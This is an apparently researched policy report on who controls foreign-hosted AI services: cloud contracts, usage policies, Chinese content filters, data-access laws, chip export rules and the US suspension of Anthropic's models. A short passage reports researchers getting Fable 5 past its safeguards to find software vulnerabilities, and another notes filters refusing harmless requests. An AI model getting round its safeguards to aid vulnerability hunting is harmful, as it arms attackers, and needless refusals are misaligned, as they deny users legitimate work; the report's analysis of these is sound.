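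With that accuracy, someone spying on citizens could be confident about each person flagged. The attack would be a poor way to enforce a usage policy, because it would miss at least four out of five conversations on the topic. The researchers also found that adding random padding, grouping words together or inserting dummy packets weakened the attack but did not stop it. They tested commercial services, but a ministry that streams answers from its own servers would produce similar patterns. The owner of the network could then learn something about citizens' questions even if the owner of the building and the maker of the chips could not.

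### The ministry's chatbot under four contracts

The table assumes that the ministry uses ordinary settings, that nobody breaks a promise or tampers with the machines, and that Oracle runs the cloud services in iXAfrica's building.

| Form of service | Who can read citizens' questions | What the companies see besides | Who can block one answer | Who else can stop the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
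| Managed model service | The ministry; the operator's software; sometimes staff of the operator or model provider | Account, payments, number and timing of requests | The ministry and the operator | The operator, by closing the account or withdrawing the model |
| Rented virtual servers | The ministry | Account, servers, hours, load, traffic patterns | The ministry | Oracle, by suspending the servers or the account |
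| Rented whole machines | The ministry | Account, power, hardware health, traffic patterns | The ministry | Oracle, by disconnecting or taking back the machines |
| Space for its own servers | The ministry | Rack power, visitors, traffic if iXAfrica supplies the connection | The ministry | iXAfrica, by cutting the power or ending the lease |

In the first three cases, iXAfrica could also cut the power to the whole hall. Under all four contracts, a Kenyan court could order the ministry to change or close the chatbot.

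If Washington ordered American companies to stop serving the ministry, a chatbot on an American managed service would fail as soon as the operator complied. Oracle could stop a chatbot on its virtual servers or whole machines just as fast, but the ministry could restart it elsewhere if it had kept copies of the Qwen files and its own software, and could find enough chips. A chatbot on the ministry's own servers in iXAfrica's building would keep running, although the ministry might struggle to replace a broken American chip.

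The same independence makes some abuse harder to catch. If criminals used the chatbot to write fraudulent messages in the government's name, the operator of a managed service might notice the pattern and warn the ministry. On rented servers, Oracle would see only a somewhat busier machine, and iXAfrica only slightly higher electricity use. A ministry that moved the chatbot onto its own servers to keep foreign reviewers out would therefore have to set up filters, keep logs and employ someone to read them.

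## Whose usage policies apply

A company that can stop the ministry's chatbot can also set conditions for running it. When the ministry buys a model through another company's cloud, it usually accepts several usage policies, from the model provider, the cloud operator and perhaps a reseller. The model provider's policy typically bans certain kinds of content and fields of use, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). The cloud operator's policy covers everything a customer does on its cloud, including email and file storage. Some of these rules are stricter than the host country's law, and others are so vague that a customer can hardly tell what they forbid.

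### How the terms stack

A contract normally binds only those who agree to it. Anthropic has no contract with a citizen who types a question into a Kenyan government website, so companies make each buyer responsible for the users it supplies. Google Cloud forbids customers and resellers to break its acceptable use policy or let third parties or end users break it. Qwen Cloud makes customers responsible for everyone who uses its services through them. If a citizen persuaded a ministry's chatbot running on Qwen Cloud to produce something defamatory, Alibaba could treat the ministry as in breach.

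A model provider's rules can reach users through other companies' products. JetBrains, a Czech company that makes tools for programmers, sells an AI assistant that relies on other companies' models. In its usage policy for China, JetBrains prohibits weapons development, military use and espionage, and cites the AI providers' restrictions as the reason. A programmer in Shanghai is therefore subject to the rules of a model provider they may never have heard of. Sometimes the seller issues the rules in its own name. Alibaba Cloud (2024), which sells the American software company Salesforce's products in China, has an AI usage policy for them that customers must follow in addition to an older policy.

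Operators differ on what happens when two sets of terms cover the same service. At Qwen Cloud, if a customer signs a separate agreement for a third party's product, that agreement replaces Alibaba's terms for the product. Huawei mostly applies both sets. Huawei Cloud's *MaaS Service Agreement*, updated in July 2026, requires customers of its managed model service to follow both Huawei's terms and the licence of each model, because the models belong to other companies. Customers who buy model services from outside sellers on Huawei's marketplace contract directly with those sellers, and Huawei accepts no responsibility for what the sellers supply. A customer that buys through one of Huawei's partners may have to sign another agreement.

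Permission in one contract does not cancel a ban in another, so the ministry would have to follow the strictest rule that applies. Huawei's service accepts only business users outside Hong Kong and limits them to internal work, such as processing company documents or helping employees. It also requires a person to review and approve the outputs before use. Read literally, these terms would prevent the ministry from running a chatbot that answers the public live, even if the model's licence and Kenyan law both allow it.

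Operators usually give themselves the right to enforce their rules without accepting a duty to do so. Huawei Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* lets the company investigate breaches but does not oblige it to, while customers must immediately report any breach they learn of. Customers of its model service must also assess security, keep records and review content. The company that wrote a rule may be unable to see whether anyone breaks it. Anthropic, for example, receives no content from Claude Fable 5 customers on AWS, so it relies on Amazon to notice abuse there. A contract can therefore ban a use for years without anyone checking whether customers comply.

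### What American and Chinese operators forbid

Microsoft and Alibaba have fairly specific rules on surveillance. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, as Microsoft (2025) confirmed during the Israeli case described below. In its *Model Governance*, Alibaba forbids using Qwen for surveillance, unauthorised data collection or face recognition without explicit consent. It also asks customers to avoid official law enforcement, predictive policing and surveillance "unless explicitly permitted", but does not say whose permission counts. If a government can give itself permission, the rule restrains private firms much more than police forces.

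Google Cloud's general policy bans violating other people's legal rights, so it protects people less where privacy law is weak. Google's separate rules for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, also forbid tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Huawei bans invading third parties' privacy and secretly intercepting data, but has no clause specifically on surveillance. A government that collects data under its own surveillance law could plausibly argue that it complies with Huawei's rules.

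None of the four companies has a general ban on military customers. Microsoft kept serving Israel's defence ministry after it cut off some services to one of the ministry's units. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, but that pledge had covered only Google's own work, not its customers'. Alibaba forbids using Qwen to promote violence or terrorism, or to interfere with power grids or voting machines, but does not mention weapons or armed forces. Huawei's policy doesn't mention them either, and it has no AI clause. The almost identical European version dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared.

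Some model providers set the stricter limits on weapons, including those behind the JetBrains policy and Anthropic, with its exception for autonomous weapons. On weapons, the ministry's choice of model would probably matter more than its choice of cloud.

The Chinese companies differ most from the American ones on political content. Qwen Cloud's international customers may not submit content that is "objectionable" on grounds such as public order, public security or "national harmony". Huawei's model customers must respect public order and "good customs". Microsoft's standard filters have no political category. Google's rules for generative AI ban misleading claims about governments and elections, but a customer can criticise a government if the claims are accurate.

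Alibaba also builds political limits into some of its tools. According to Qwen Cloud's documentation, customers who clone a voice may not supply recordings that contain sensitive political words, and one transcription model always filters words that Alibaba considers sensitive. If a parliament used this model to transcribe its debates, some words might be missing from the record.

Microsoft and Alibaba keep some control over the safety filters on their services. Huawei leaves more of the checking to customers, who have to review their own content and the model's answers. This gives customers more freedom, but it protects the public only if they carry out the checks. Huawei's terms might appeal to a ministry that wants to avoid a foreign company's filters, but Huawei processes every request in mainland China.

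### Whether mainland content rules apply abroad

China's main rules on generative AI apply to services for the "public within the PRC", a phrase that is interpreted very widely, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. A chatbot for users in Kenya appears to fall outside these rules. But Huawei processes foreign customers' requests on machines in China, over which Chinese authorities have territorial power. Huawei promises to delete the content as soon as the model has answered, and makes customers responsible for ensuring that sending it across the border is legal. Alibaba Cloud lets customers choose whether their requests are processed in mainland China. It processes requests sent through Singapore anywhere except the mainland, and those sent through Beijing only on the mainland.

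Alibaba's contracts also differ by location, though not by much. Alibaba Cloud's *General Terms of Service* for the mainland ban content that harms social order or breaks "national policies". The international terms leave out national policies but include the "national harmony" clause. Alibaba could use either wording against political criticism, so the contracts alone do not show how it treats foreign customers.

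Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested what Chinese companies block in practice. They wrote 80 politically sensitive questions, translated them into English and two forms of written Chinese, and entered them on the chat websites of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In February 2025 they ran tests from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen consistently blocked the same questions in all three places before the model answered. Baidu was less consistent but blocked 14 questions at the search stage everywhere.

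The companies evidently did not relax these blocks for users in the three places. The researchers did not test from mainland China, so they could not tell whether users there face further restrictions. They tested free chat websites, but a ministry would more likely buy a paid service for software developers.

Some paid services have similar blocks. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how models respond to political influence requests, sent 200 prompts critical of China to Moonshot AI's service. Moonshot blocked 55 of them before its Kimi K3 model could answer. Filters can also block nonpolitical questions. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models about companies' annual reports. Chinese content filters refused 0.08% of attempts, sometimes for no clear reason, which is rare enough for most businesses to ignore. Refusals depended as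 much on how he accessed the model as on which model he used.

This makes it important to know whether a restriction is in the service or in the model. Ablove and colleagues found that the open-weight versions lacked the blocks they had seen on the chat websites. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an early comparison of Chinese models, went further and treated the downloadable versions as uncensored. That is not true of every model. *R1dacted* (2025) examined topics that DeepSeek's R1 model refuses to discuss but other makers' models will. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence that such refusals persist across languages and pass to smaller models trained on R1's answers. DeepSeek must therefore have trained the refusals into the model itself.

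The effect varies widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests in *InfoOps Bench*, but only 18% of those critical of China. For ten of the 19 models in the benchmark, the difference was under ten percentage points.

| Where the restriction is | Example | Chinese managed service | Copy on the ministry's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Qwen Cloud's "national harmony" clause | Applies | Does not apply, though the model's licence does |
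| Filter around the model | Moonshot's blocks on prompts critical of China | Applies | Does not apply |
| The model's training | DeepSeek R1's refusals | Applies | Applies unless developers retrain the model |

Tests can mislead when they don't separate a model's refusals from blocks by the platform that hosts it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) counts a block by Alibaba's platform as a refusal by Qwen, so its scores describe Alibaba's service and may not apply to a copy of Qwen running in Nairobi. Other companies that host Qwen may add their own controls. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosts of the same open-weight model use different safety filters.

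In China, by comparison, a local company, Ningxia Western Cloud Data, operates Amazon's Ningxia cloud region and applies its own usage policy, Western Cloud Data's *Acceptable Use Policy for Amazon Web Services (Ningxia Region)* (2022). Its service terms require customers who offer generative AI in China to complete any security assessments and official filings that Chinese law requires, so Western Cloud Data applies host-country rules to a service built on American technology. The case shows that an American brand on a cloud service does not guarantee American rules, but it cannot show whether the operator or the host country matters more, because both are Chinese.

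### Who may be a customer

Model providers also decide who may buy. American providers usually publish a list of countries where they sell. Even before September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China either. But a Chinese company can get around these lists by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and buying from there.

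Anthropic closed this gap on 5 September 2025. It barred organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, "regardless of where they operate", according to Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic said it was concerned that foreign subsidiaries could use its technology for military purposes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). It was the first American AI company to limit sales in this way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The rule could cost it hundreds of millions in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

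Suppose a Malaysian family's company and a subsidiary of a Chinese group rent space in the same Malaysian data centre. Anthropic will sell to the family's company but not to the subsidiary, although both work under Malaysian law. Who owns the building matters only if the owner also wants to use Claude. Similarly, Anthropic would sell to a Kenyan company with a 40% Chinese shareholder but not to one with a 60% Chinese shareholder. To apply this rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns its customers, which is difficult when shareholders hold their stakes through several other companies.

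Anthropic's rule resembles the headquarters rule that the US government applies to AI chips, but it is a private decision, so Anthropic can change it without a legislature's approval. The Chinese operators' conditions depend more on the customer's location and type. Huawei does not sell its model service in the EU. Alibaba assigns customers to one of several subsidiaries by billing address, and reserves the right to deny or limit access for particular users at its discretion.

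Ownership can also cost an existing customer its service, as Microsoft's dispute with an Indian oil refiner showed.

### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. On 18 July 2025 the EU included Nayara in new sanctions against Russia, and within days Microsoft suspended its services to the company, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The sanctions also made shipowners want to end their contracts with Nayara and forced it to cut production.

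Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, accusing it of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions and of restricting access to Nayara's own data (WorldECR, *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension*, 2025). The court gave Microsoft formal notice of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (WorldECR, 2025).

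According to Thyagarajan, in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, Nayara withdrew its petition once it had its services back. The judge therefore did not settle whether Microsoft could lawfully suspend an Indian customer because of European sanctions, though Nayara said that the court had decided the case in its favour. The court allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred. Microsoft told the press that it was still discussing the matter with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

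The EU imposed these sanctions, not Microsoft's home state or the customer's country. They still affected a refinery in India because Microsoft has large operations in Europe, which gave it a strong reason to avoid breaching EU law. Nayara could fight back because Microsoft had an Indian subsidiary to sue and the court acted within days. A customer in a country where Microsoft has no subsidiary would have found this much harder.

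The case also shows that whether a usage policy applies can depend on where a company sets its ownership threshold. If Anthropic's 50% threshold counted only Rosneft's stake, Nayara would fall just below it, even though the EU listed Nayara.

### The Israeli surveillance archive

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. The newspaper had investigated with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). On 15 August Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.

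On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. The company's review had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

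The reviewers examined Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open any of the ministry's content. Microsoft could see how much storage its customer was using, but journalists had to find out what was stored there. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments to customers. The same kind of commitment that stops a foreign operator from looking through the Kenyan ministry's data also stopped Microsoft from examining a surveillance programme.

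The unit also appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, several weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the archive to AWS, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The surveillance may well have continued after Microsoft ended its part in it.

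No company appears to have announced a comparable withdrawal from a customer in the Gulf, Southeast Asia or Africa in 2026. This is weak evidence that none took place, because operators have little reason to publicise disputes with customers. The Israeli case became public through leaks and the Nayara case through a lawsuit.

### A check on abuse or foreign private rule

For people with no protection in local law, a foreign company's policy may be the only restraint on government surveillance. The people whose calls the Israeli unit recorded had no contract with Microsoft and little hope of stopping the recording in court. Microsoft acted within two months, faster than most courts could have, and cut off only certain services to one unit. If a government in Africa or the Gulf used a cloud service to track its critics, an operator with a similar rule could cut off that service. Local law might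 permit the surveillance, but it would not normally oblige a foreign company to support it.

Microsoft alone decides whether to act against abuse of its services. Smith said the company is "not a government or a country" and chooses what to offer its customers. That is a good reason for Microsoft to refuse a customer, but it is less reassuring to a government whose hospitals or tax office depend on that choice. Microsoft sold these services to the Israeli ministry until the press reported on their use, and an abuse that drew less attention might have continued.

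Operators use the same contractual power to impose rules that have little to do with protecting people. If a Kenyan newspaper ran a chatbot on Qwen Cloud, Alibaba could suspend the newspaper's service if, in Alibaba's "sole opinion", the articles offended against national harmony. Alibaba can suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice. A customer who objects has to go to arbitration in Singapore, conducted in English before three arbitrators. Even if the customer wins, Alibaba's standard terms generally limit compensation to the fees paid in that calendar year or $100, whichever is more, unless the service-level agreement sets a higher sum. If Huawei suspects a breach, its terms allow it to close the account and immediately delete the customer's content, without liability.

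How far a usage policy restrains abuse depends a good deal on its wording and on the customer's chances of challenging a decision. A ban on mass surveillance of civilians gives customers fair warning, and outsiders can judge whether the company applied it correctly, but a ban on content that harms national harmony is too vague for anyone to judge. Nayara got its services back after suing in its own country, and a Kenyan court might similarly help a Kenyan customer if the operator had staff or assets in Kenya. Large customers can also negotiate in advance for longer notice, written reasons and disputes heard in a local court, but a ministry that accepts the standard terms online does not get these protections.

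## How home states act through their companies

Oracle has to obey American law whatever it promises the Kenyan ministry in a contract, just as Alibaba has to obey Chinese law. Home states use this in three main ways. They order operators to hand over customers' data, set conditions that chip exporters must meet, and order companies to restrict or withdraw a service they run, such as an AI model.

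### Orders to hand over data

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the warrant did not cover data outside the United States. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which extended such warrants to data stored abroad.

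The Act requires companies that provide communication or remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. It therefore covers data on a server in Nairobi if Oracle controls them. A French or Kenyan cloud company that does enough business in the United States could also receive an order, because the duty does not depend on ownership or headquarters. American ownership matters because it removes any doubt about jurisdiction. A local company with no American business would usually be out of reach.

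Investigators normally need a warrant to read the content of messages, so they must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to suspect a crime. But the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let American intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each.

The data Oracle could hand over under an order depends on the service the ministry bought. If the ministry used a managed model service, Oracle could hand over any questions and answers it had stored. If the ministry rented virtual servers, Oracle could hand over the disks, but these would be unreadable if the ministry had encrypted them and kept the keys, because the CLOUD Act creates no new duty to decrypt. iXAfrica would have nothing to hand over.

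Two Chinese laws have similar effects. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep it secret, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data for national security or a criminal case, though those bodies must first go through an approval procedure. Article 36 of the same law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval.

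Neither China's Data Security Law nor its intelligence law has a clause like the American one on data stored abroad. The Data Security Law mainly covers data handling inside China, though it extends to activities elsewhere that harm Chinese security or interests. In a 2018 opinion for Huawei, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that the intelligence law does not bind Huawei's subsidiaries and staff outside China. That may be a fair reading of the text, but the parent company and its executives are in China, where they could receive a secret request that no foreign court would examine.

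The choice of Chinese service therefore matters for a Kenyan customer. Huawei processes model requests in mainland China, so Article 35 clearly covers them until Huawei deletes them. It is disputed whether Chinese law also covers requests that Alibaba processes in Singapore. An American company can contest an order before a judge, as Microsoft did, but the two Chinese laws set out no comparable procedure, so outsiders have little evidence of how often China makes such demands of its cloud companies abroad or how the companies respond.

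### The headquarters rule

If a government banned only shipments of AI chips to China, a Chinese company could still buy them through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The United States therefore applied its controls according to the buyer's parent company as well as the delivery address. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, gives the history in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

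From 17 November 2023, the headquarters rule required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This applied wherever the company itself was located. In this first version, the exporter had to know who the chips were for, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

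In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most advanced chips almost anywhere. A first tier of close allies got easy terms, arms-embargoed countries faced a near-ban, and everyone else, including Kenya, Malaysia and the Emirates, faced limits on quantity.

Under this rule, the permission a company could get depended on its nationality. A large cloud company from the United States or a close ally could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres around the world, as long as it put no more than 7% of its AI compute in any one country in the middle group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States. A company from the middle group could apply for only one country at a time.

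The Diffusion Rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a copy of the model. In the middle group of countries, only companies headquartered in the first tier could store the weights of the most powerful models, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Open-weight models were exempt. Had the rule survived, it would have let American companies but not Kenyan ones store the weights of a top closed model in Nairobi.

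On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that BIS had not issued a replacement by early June 2026. It also reports that on 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The office cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the finding probably changed little in practice.

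The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters rule for the most advanced chips into its own worldwide licence requirement. After BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters asked whether the headquarters rule still applied. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that it did. The policy of non-enforcement does not cover chips for companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

The rule is now somewhat stricter than in 2023. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that because the requirement stayed in its new place in the regulations, an exporter can break it without knowing who the customer's parent is. Exporters therefore have to trace each customer's owners, as Crowell & Moring, another law firm, advises. Anthropic sets its threshold at 50%, but the BIS guidance refers to an "ultimate parent company" without giving a percentage, so a Kenyan company with a large Chinese minority shareholder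 might get different answers from different sellers.

BIS allows "bona fide" operators of existing data centres that otherwise follow the export rules to keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of the chips they have "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia with chips that arrived without a licence can apparently keep running, although it might find it hard to buy more.

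Whether a licence is needed depends on who the chips are for, not on who owns the building. Oracle could presumably install its chips in a hall owned by a Chinese landlord, but a Chinese cloud company would need a licence to put chips in iXAfrica's hall. If a Chinese group bought a local cloud company such as the one behind Servernah, the existing servers could stay but new chips would need a licence.

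### What the January 2026 rule asks of Chinese buyers

BIS has since relaxed its policy for some sales to China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, BIS reviews applications to ship chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China or Macau case by case. Previously it presumed that they should be refused. To qualify, chips must score below 21,000 on a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

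The relaxation does not cover Chinese-owned companies outside China, for which BIS kept the presumption of refusal. A Chinese group may therefore have a better chance of getting an H200 chip for Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Malaysia.

| Who wants the chips | American position after the May 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | BIS does not enforce the licence requirement |
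| Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
| Company in China, H200 or weaker, shipped from the United States | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Company in China, stronger chips | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
| Chinese group renting time on a Malaysian company's chips | Usually no licence needed for the rental |

Some conditions protect American buyers. For example, exports to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. Others, unusually, govern what happens in the data centre after delivery. The buyer must run know-your-customer checks that keep military and other barred users from reaching the chips remotely. If it rents out computing power, it must not pass models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS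 agrees, or give barred users remote access to them.

The applicant must also list any intended remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are located there. For a Chinese cloud company, those users would probably be most of its customers for these chips. The United States would then have part of a Chinese operator's customer list and a say in its access rules, even though no American company runs the service.

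These conditions apply only to sales in China and Macau, so they do not cover a data centre in Kenya or Malaysia. The US government can attach similar terms to chips for other countries, and a separate July 2026 rule sets terms for the United Arab Emirates.

### Renting what a company may not buy

A Chinese company that cannot buy chips for its Malaysian subsidiary can rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owns. The renter sends data to the data centre and gets results back without receiving a chip. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not treat cloud computing as an export, and took that position in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014.

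The gap is narrower for military uses. BIS warned in May 2025 that companies may need a licence if they know that a customer from an arms-embargoed country will use the chips to train AI for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. For ordinary commercial use, the headquarters rule restricts who may own chips but not who may use them.

The Remote Access Security Act passed the US House of Representatives on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access to American technology where its use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. If the bill became law, BIS would still have to write the rules.

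Senator Dave McCormick's office announced a Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025 (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and Congress had not passed either version by the end of June 2026.

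American rules on customer checks are even weaker. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training very large models, but the Biden administration did not finalise the proposal before leaving office. On 26 June 2026 two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A Malaysian operator that rents out American chips therefore has no general duty under American law to identify its customers, although its chip supplier may require it to do so in the sales contract.

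### Withdrawing a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Customers outside the United States had access to Fable 5 for three days.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for some transaction. Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip makers about particular customers in China, but this one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic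 "Export Controls Directive"* calls that breadth unprecedented.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, prompted the order by finding a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic replied that the method exposed no capability that other models lacked. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order denied foreigners an American model but left them a Chinese one that could do the same thing.

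#### The legal basis

The order cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other requires a licence for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither provision describes using a model over the internet as an export.

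*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might control. Model weights fit export law best, but they stay on the provider's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. The order restricted access to the running model, which is the hardest of the three to fit into export law.

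Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the case against the government in more detail. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. A user of Fable 5 sees answers, never the weights or code. The government could reply that rivals can train a copy on a model's answers (distillation). But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, and the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

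The order is also hard to reconcile with the rental gap. If sending questions to an American model from Kenya is an export, running jobs on American chips from Kenya would seem to be one too. Mayer Brown warns that BIS could extend the same reasoning to many cloud services. BIS might then close the rental gap without waiting for Congress, though no court has tested the legal basis for doing so.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with Canadian staff working from Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, TechSpot reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not test the order.

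#### What it meant for customers abroad

Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, so a ministry using Fable 5 would have had to move to an older Anthropic model or to another provider. This was true wherever the servers were and whether the ministry had bought the model from Anthropic or through a cloud company.

Commerce eased the controls for American organisations first. On 26 June it waived the licence for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on 1 July, but customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for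 Anthropic to restore it there.

Anthropic worked with the American government to develop a tighter safety filter for the returning model. It blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless programming requests more often and passes them to an older model.

Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity to the US government and to cooperate on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

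Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch", a description Christakis disputes in *The Anthropic episode*. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and it turned to export law because it had no other quick way to force a withdrawal. Export law separates Americans from foreigners, so the order did too. Christakis is probably right about the motive, since Americans also lost access, but the motive makes little difference to the risk for foreign customers. His argument that the measure did not favour Americans fits the last days of the episode less well, when selected American organisations had Mythos 5 and partners abroad were still waiting.

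The US government has since moved towards reviewing models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that an executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The administration completed the framework in August without publishing it, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, says it amounts to licensing. Customers abroad may therefore get some American models later than selected American organisations, without knowing the criteria.

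### When host law forbids what home law demands

The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask an American court to cancel or narrow an order for records if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia were the first to conclude such agreements, and Kenya does not appear to have one. If Kenyan law forbade Oracle to send abroad records that an American court demanded, Oracle would therefore probably have to rely on the older doctrine of comity, under which a court weighs the two countries' interests.

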